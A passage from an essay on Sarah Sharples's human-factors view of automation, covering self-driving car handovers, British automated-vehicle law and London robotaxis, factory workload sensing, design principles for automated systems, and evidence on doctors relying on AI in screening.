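Waymo's service also lends some support to Sharples's insistence on a human fallback. Its passengers don't have to take over, but the company still employs people to do parts of that job. Specialists sit behind the wheel during its freeway tests, and remote staff help cars that get into difficulty. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" and not autonomous, because of the people working behind the scenes. A remote worker who has to make sense of an unfamiliar street in a hurry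 presumably faces a problem similar to that of a driver taking back control, but sees less and can't feel the car move.

Skipping level 3 is also easier for a taxi company than for a carmaker. A taxi company can keep its cars off roads they can't handle, but a private owner will expect the car to make the whole trip home. That owner may have to choose between a car that sometimes hands back control and one that sometimes stops.

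### What a pedestrian can see

Pedestrians also have to judge what an automated car is doing. When Lord Oxburgh asked whether such cars would carry a visible sign, Sharples said she believed that Volvo had decided to make its more automated cars look like any others, for fear that people would behave irresponsibly around them. The decision surprised her. She said pedestrians already judge how a vehicle is behaving before they cross, and her instinct was to "give pedestrians a little more credit" and let them make an informed decision. She thought they might need more help than before, such as lights on the front of the car, because automated cars would probably brake more gently and electric ones make less noise.

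Merat had just described a European trial in Sardinia in which an automated vehicle stopped for two men who were chatting in its path. They looked over and carried on talking. The example supports both sides, because the men were safe but the vehicle was stuck, and a carmaker could reasonably worry about people doing this on purpose.

Researchers at Nottingham later tested three kinds of display on a car that appeared to have no driver. A "ghost driver", hidden inside a suit that looked like the seat, drove it around the campus for five days. The most human-looking display had a face and the message "I am giving way". The researchers wanted to leave the decision to cross to pedestrians, much as Sharples had suggested, so none of the displays included an instruction to cross.

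People looked more often at the car with the face, and some smiled or laughed. Large and colleagues concluded that such displays seem to encourage safe crossing. But from their description, the study mainly compared one display with another, so it is better evidence about how to mark a car than about whether to mark it at all. It also couldn't show whether people would start to take advantage once the novelty wore off.

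### British law and London's first rides

Sharples returned to the subject as the government's transport adviser, in a lecture at the Royal Institution on 27 September 2022. According to the University of Edinburgh's *The Turing Lectures* (2022), the lecture covered how to get research into policy and legislation quickly, and how to make self-driving vehicles benefit individuals, society and the economy.

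The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in 2024, calls a person who may have to take over the "user-in-charge". This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A car that can demand a handover must do so in a way the user-in-charge is likely to notice, give them enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if they don't respond. The last requirement includes part of Graham's idea of a car that looks after itself. The Nottingham results suggest that "enough time" will be hard to define, because some drivers wandered out of their lane even after a minute's warning.

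The Act allows ministers to reserve certain marketing terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to mislead people about whether a car can drive itself. Tesla has already renamed its FSD ("Full Self-Driving") system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, connects the new name with the company's efforts to win approval there and in Britain.

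The government's draft safety principles expect automated vehicles to behave predictably around other road users, including pedestrians, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Most of this is not yet in operation. Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026) reports that the government plans to implement the wider framework in the second half of 2027.

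A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. The service began on 3 September, under a one-year trial of up to 15 cars. Wayve's system drives while a trained driver watches, ready to intervene. This is a level 2 task, and it is hard for the driver to stay alert when little happens. To remove the driver, the companies would need a government permit and the consent of Transport for London.

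Londoners are divided over self-driving cars. Before the service began, more than 140,000 people had used the Uber app to ask for a better chance of getting a Wayve car, according to the companies. But in a June YouGov survey of 1,053 adults in London, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. The most common worry was how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations.

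The London Assembly Transport Committee has similar doubts. In October, its *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questioned whether safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads. The committee had also heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with the emergency services.

Londoners are more relaxed about rail. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, most would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a member of staff on board.

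## What does her view ask of people who build robots and AI tools?

When digital technology changes a job without replacing the worker, the worker often keeps the tasks that were hard to automate. In *HindSight*, Sharples, drawing on Bainbridge, calls this "leftover automation", a piecemeal set of tasks that can affect situation awareness, job satisfaction and performance.

In a warehouse where robots carry the shelves, the remaining worker might pick up dropped parcels, replace torn labels and free stuck robots. The only thing these chores have in common is that the robots can't do them, so the worker learns little from them about how the warehouse is running.

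The lonely polisher in Sharples's mirrored-metal factory is better off in one way, because polishing is a complete and highly skilled task. But if the polisher leaves without a successor, a largely automated factory can't finish its products. Taking this concern seriously would probably mean paying for a trainee well before there is a vacancy.

Another answer is to put the skill into a machine. *Future Industrial Worker* (Sharples, 2018) describes a study of whether an AI system could capture craft knowledge for autonomous precision surface manufacturing, funded by Connected Everything, a research network Sharples led. If this worked for polishing, the factory would no longer need a successor to its skilled polisher, but it might eventually have nobody who could tell why if the machine's finish got worse.

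Balfe's thesis describes a better way to divide the work, called the "complementary" principle. The designer starts with how the person and the machine will cooperate, and judges the design more by whether together they can keep performance acceptable in varied conditions than by its efficiency at any one moment.

### Robots and sensors in the factory

In her 2018 report, Sharples suggested that some factories might become hostile places built for robots, with people only occasionally going in. In others, people and robots would work side by side without cages. She didn't expect robots to take over everything, because some manual work is too difficult or expensive to automate.

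Little of her published work deals directly with trust in robots. The HRI Scale Database's *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a ten-item questionnaire that Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb published in 2016. They identified two main factors in factory workers' trust, the robot's performance and its physical attributes. Understanding, which seemed to matter to the signallers, is not one of them, perhaps because someone standing next to a robot arm cares more about whether it will hit them.

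Sharples's network also funded research on how workers react to robots. Fletcher (2019), in *ICHORD*, pointed out that the software that companies use to model people in a workspace could not predict the psychological effects of working close to a large robot.

Sharples's co-authored research on manufacturing was more about workload. In *Physiological indicators of task demand, fatigue, and cognition in future digital manufacturing*, Argyle, Marinescu and colleagues tested whether sensors could detect workload during a simulated quality inspection. They asked 36 people to look for cuts and flattened corners in pictures of cork coasters, and analysed the results for 35. People saw one coaster at a time in the easy blocks and four in the hard blocks, where three of the four had other defects, such as scratches or glue spills. Each set appeared for 1.7 seconds. People completed ten blocks of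 50 sets in 45 to 50 minutes, wearing a cap that measured blood oxygen in the brain and a chest strap, while a thermal camera filmed their faces.

In the hard blocks, errors rose from 1.1% to 3.6%, responses slowed from 0.85 to 1.2 seconds, and people reported more mental demand and less mind-wandering. The drop in mind-wandering fits Sharples's view that too little work is a problem as well as too much.

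The sensors detected much less. In the hard blocks, people breathed about 1.5 times more per minute and their noses were about a quarter of a degree cooler, relative to resting measurements. Even the difference in breathing shrank with every block and, according to the researchers' model, would have disappeared by the ninth. Heart rate did not distinguish easy blocks from hard ones. Neither difficulty nor time had a significant effect on the brain measurements, although the paper's abstract lists an effect of fatigue.

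The researchers had to discard nearly half the thermal-camera data and over half the data from most of the brain sensors, even though the participants were sitting still at a desk. The study also compared averages, so it doesn't show whether a sensor could detect that a particular inspector was struggling. An employer using this equipment might learn a lot about its employees' bodies without learning much about their workload. Sharples had asked in 2018 who owns personal data collected at work, and what rights and responsibilities come with it.

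### Responsibility for what AI produces

An inspector can look at the coaster, but Sharples predicted in 2018 that machine learning would make decisions too complex for people to comprehend, so someone would have to validate an activity "they have no chance of fully understanding". That adds to the difficulty of making people responsible for tools that are faster or more accurate than they are, which Flaig reports she raised in her 2024 lecture.

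If a tool is faster than a person, checking all its work properly uses up much of the time it saved. A person who disagrees with a more accurate tool will often be wrong, and so has a good reason to defer to it. In both cases, people can end up approving decisions they didn't really make.

Deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation can be legally awkward for doctors who read medical scans, one of Sharples's examples in *HindSight*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, explains that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor.

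Sharples also asked in the lecture how to make sure that responsibility for some parts of a task lies with the technology. A machine can't pay damages or lose its licence, so in practice the responsibility must fall on the company that makes it or the organisation that uses it. British law already moves in this direction for self-driving cars by giving the user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives itself.

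She added that AI is only as good as the data used to test it. She mentioned products that don't work equally well for people of different ethnicities, and "edge cases" that the developers of automated vehicles failed to predict. A person checking individual outputs may never notice that a product works less well for some ethnic groups. Sánchez describes an American algorithm that used past spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm picked too few Black patients for extra care. Adding more patients to the data would not have fixed this, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

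Sánchez also describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so they could not easily notice the overall pattern.

### Her remedies

Sharples called her aim "responsible automation", meaning automation that makes systems, people and the world safer. The aim is too broad to settle a design decision, but her practical proposals are more specific.

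She wants more human factors experts in industrial settings, where she said they had sometimes made an enormous difference. On a team building a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast scans, such an expert might ask whether radiologists should see the marks before or after forming their own opinion. Changing when the marks appear costs far less in a prototype than after hospitals have bought the product.

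Sharples acknowledged that companies can't do this everywhere, so other professions also need methods they can use themselves. *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a white paper from CIEHF, the professional institute she once led, offers nine principles for people who influence decisions about technology but may know little about human factors. A team that works through the principles may wrongly conclude that it no longer needs an expert.

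Experts on standards committees could influence companies that would never hire one. A standard might require the maker of the scan tool to test it with radiologists, including on cases the tool gets wrong, and not just report how accurate the tool is by itself. Sharples also wants guidance for the people who assess the safety of new systems, partly so that they know when to ask an expert.

Finally, she wants organisations to monitor systems in use and share what they learn. For the scan tool, hospitals could pool records of how often radiologists overrule it and whether they were right to. This could reveal a failure like the sepsis system's much sooner. Sánchez also proposes tracking disagreements and testing clinicians without AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated either as a safety measure. In *HindSight*, Sharples recommended combining data from the technology with interviews and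 expert observation. Sharing may be the hardest of her proposals to carry out, because a company that publishes its failures helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it.

### Twelve design principles

A more detailed set of demands comes from Balfe, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control*. Sharples was the third of the four authors. They drew up 12 principles from interviews with ten signallers and earlier research. As Balfe's thesis defines them, an automated system should

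- function consistently (reliable)
- perform its task correctly, given the information it has (competent)
- let the operator see all the information relevant to a decision (visible)
- give immediate feedback on what it is doing (observable)
- make decisions that the operator can understand in the circumstances (understandable)
- be easy for the operator to direct (directable)
- work in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones (robust)
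- leave the operator in charge and responsible for overall performance (accountable)
- make it difficult for the operator to make a mistake (error resistant)
- limit the effects of any mistake (error tolerant)
- help the operator to predict and plan ahead (proactive control)
- include some way to stop the operator's skills from fading (skill degradation).

Balfe separates reliability from competence because a system can make the same bad decision every time. She suggests using simulators to maintain people's skills when a highly automated system gives them little practice.

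The signallers interviewed generally understood ARS poorly and struggled to predict it, but they had found largely successful ways to cope. This complicates Sharples's emphasis on understanding. Good understanding may make a system easier to work with, but it may not be essential, at least for experts who have years to learn how the system usually behaves.

The principle that a system should be understandable is probably the most demanding one for today's AI tools. Balfe wrote that operators need to know what a system takes into account, but not how its algorithms work. She also recommended choosing understandable automation even if it is less powerful. That choice is harder in cancer screening, where a less powerful tool may miss cancers. Adding an explanation afterwards isn't necessarily a solution. Sánchez warns that it may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

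Balfe's principle of accountability holds that computers can't be responsible, so designers must give the operator the means to control them. The arrangement Sharples criticised in 2024 follows only half of this principle, because it makes someone accountable without giving them that control.

In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Sharples's Nottingham colleagues Golightly and Dadashi applied ten of the principles to software for replanning train services after a disruption. They concluded that staff should be able to see the reasoning behind each option and keep adjusting the plan as events change, and that staff should remain accountable for the plan. They also warned that people may disregard tools they use only in emergencies.

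### Doctors working with AI

Sweden's MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), and the rate of correct all-clears was the same. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

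Doctors do much worse when AI is wrong. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, researchers showed ten correct AI suggestions to build confidence, then made 12 of the next 40 incorrect. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated about 20% of scans correctly, down from about 80% when it was right. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Ten correct suggestions were evidently enough to make the radiologists trust the AI far too much. The AI was fake and made far more mistakes than a real product would, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often patients would suffer.

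An AI tool can also mislead people when it flags nothing. In a study of ten NHS breast-screening readers, an AI system missed some cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

Whether doctors lose their skills is less clear. In the three months before AI was introduced at four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sharples worried about this kind of loss, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so a heavier workload may explain the drop.

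Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill overall.

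The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. Its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, not much less than the fall in the Polish study. It also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, although much of AI's benefit in an earlier trial came from very small adenomas. And AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

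Doctors who train with AI may even perform better later when working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported this result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, but their study included only six people.

### When a human check makes things worse

Sharples's view has a problem when the machine is better than the person checking it. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now several generations old, so the gap would presumably be larger with a current model.

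A check helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. A doctor who catches half its mistakes but wrongly overrules 3% of its right answers corrects 2.5 cases and gets nearly three others wrong. Checking can also delay treatment. An AI system that detected blocked arteries in stroke patients and alerted the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. If a specialist had to approve every alert first, some of that time would be lost. Hearing that a doctor has checked the result may also reassure patients even when the check hasn't made them safer.

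Sharples can reply that her view doesn't require a person to check every output. She asks when responsibility should lie with technology, which leaves room for other arrangements. Balfe accepted in her thesis that designers could sometimes remove the human from the control loop, usually where the data and the task are very well defined, though she noted that even then people want a human override.

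Screening for diabetic eye disease may be such a case. In a trial of 900 people, an autonomous system correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. People could then concentrate on deciding which patients the system suits, watching its overall results and treating the patients it refers. Sharples's 2018 report said that anyone legally responsible for safety needs enough information, in the right form, to make decisions effectively. So it seems that a hospital that can't give a doctor that information shouldn't hold the doctor responsible for the machine's decision.

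To find out whether a human check is worth having, researchers would need to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Swedish trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.
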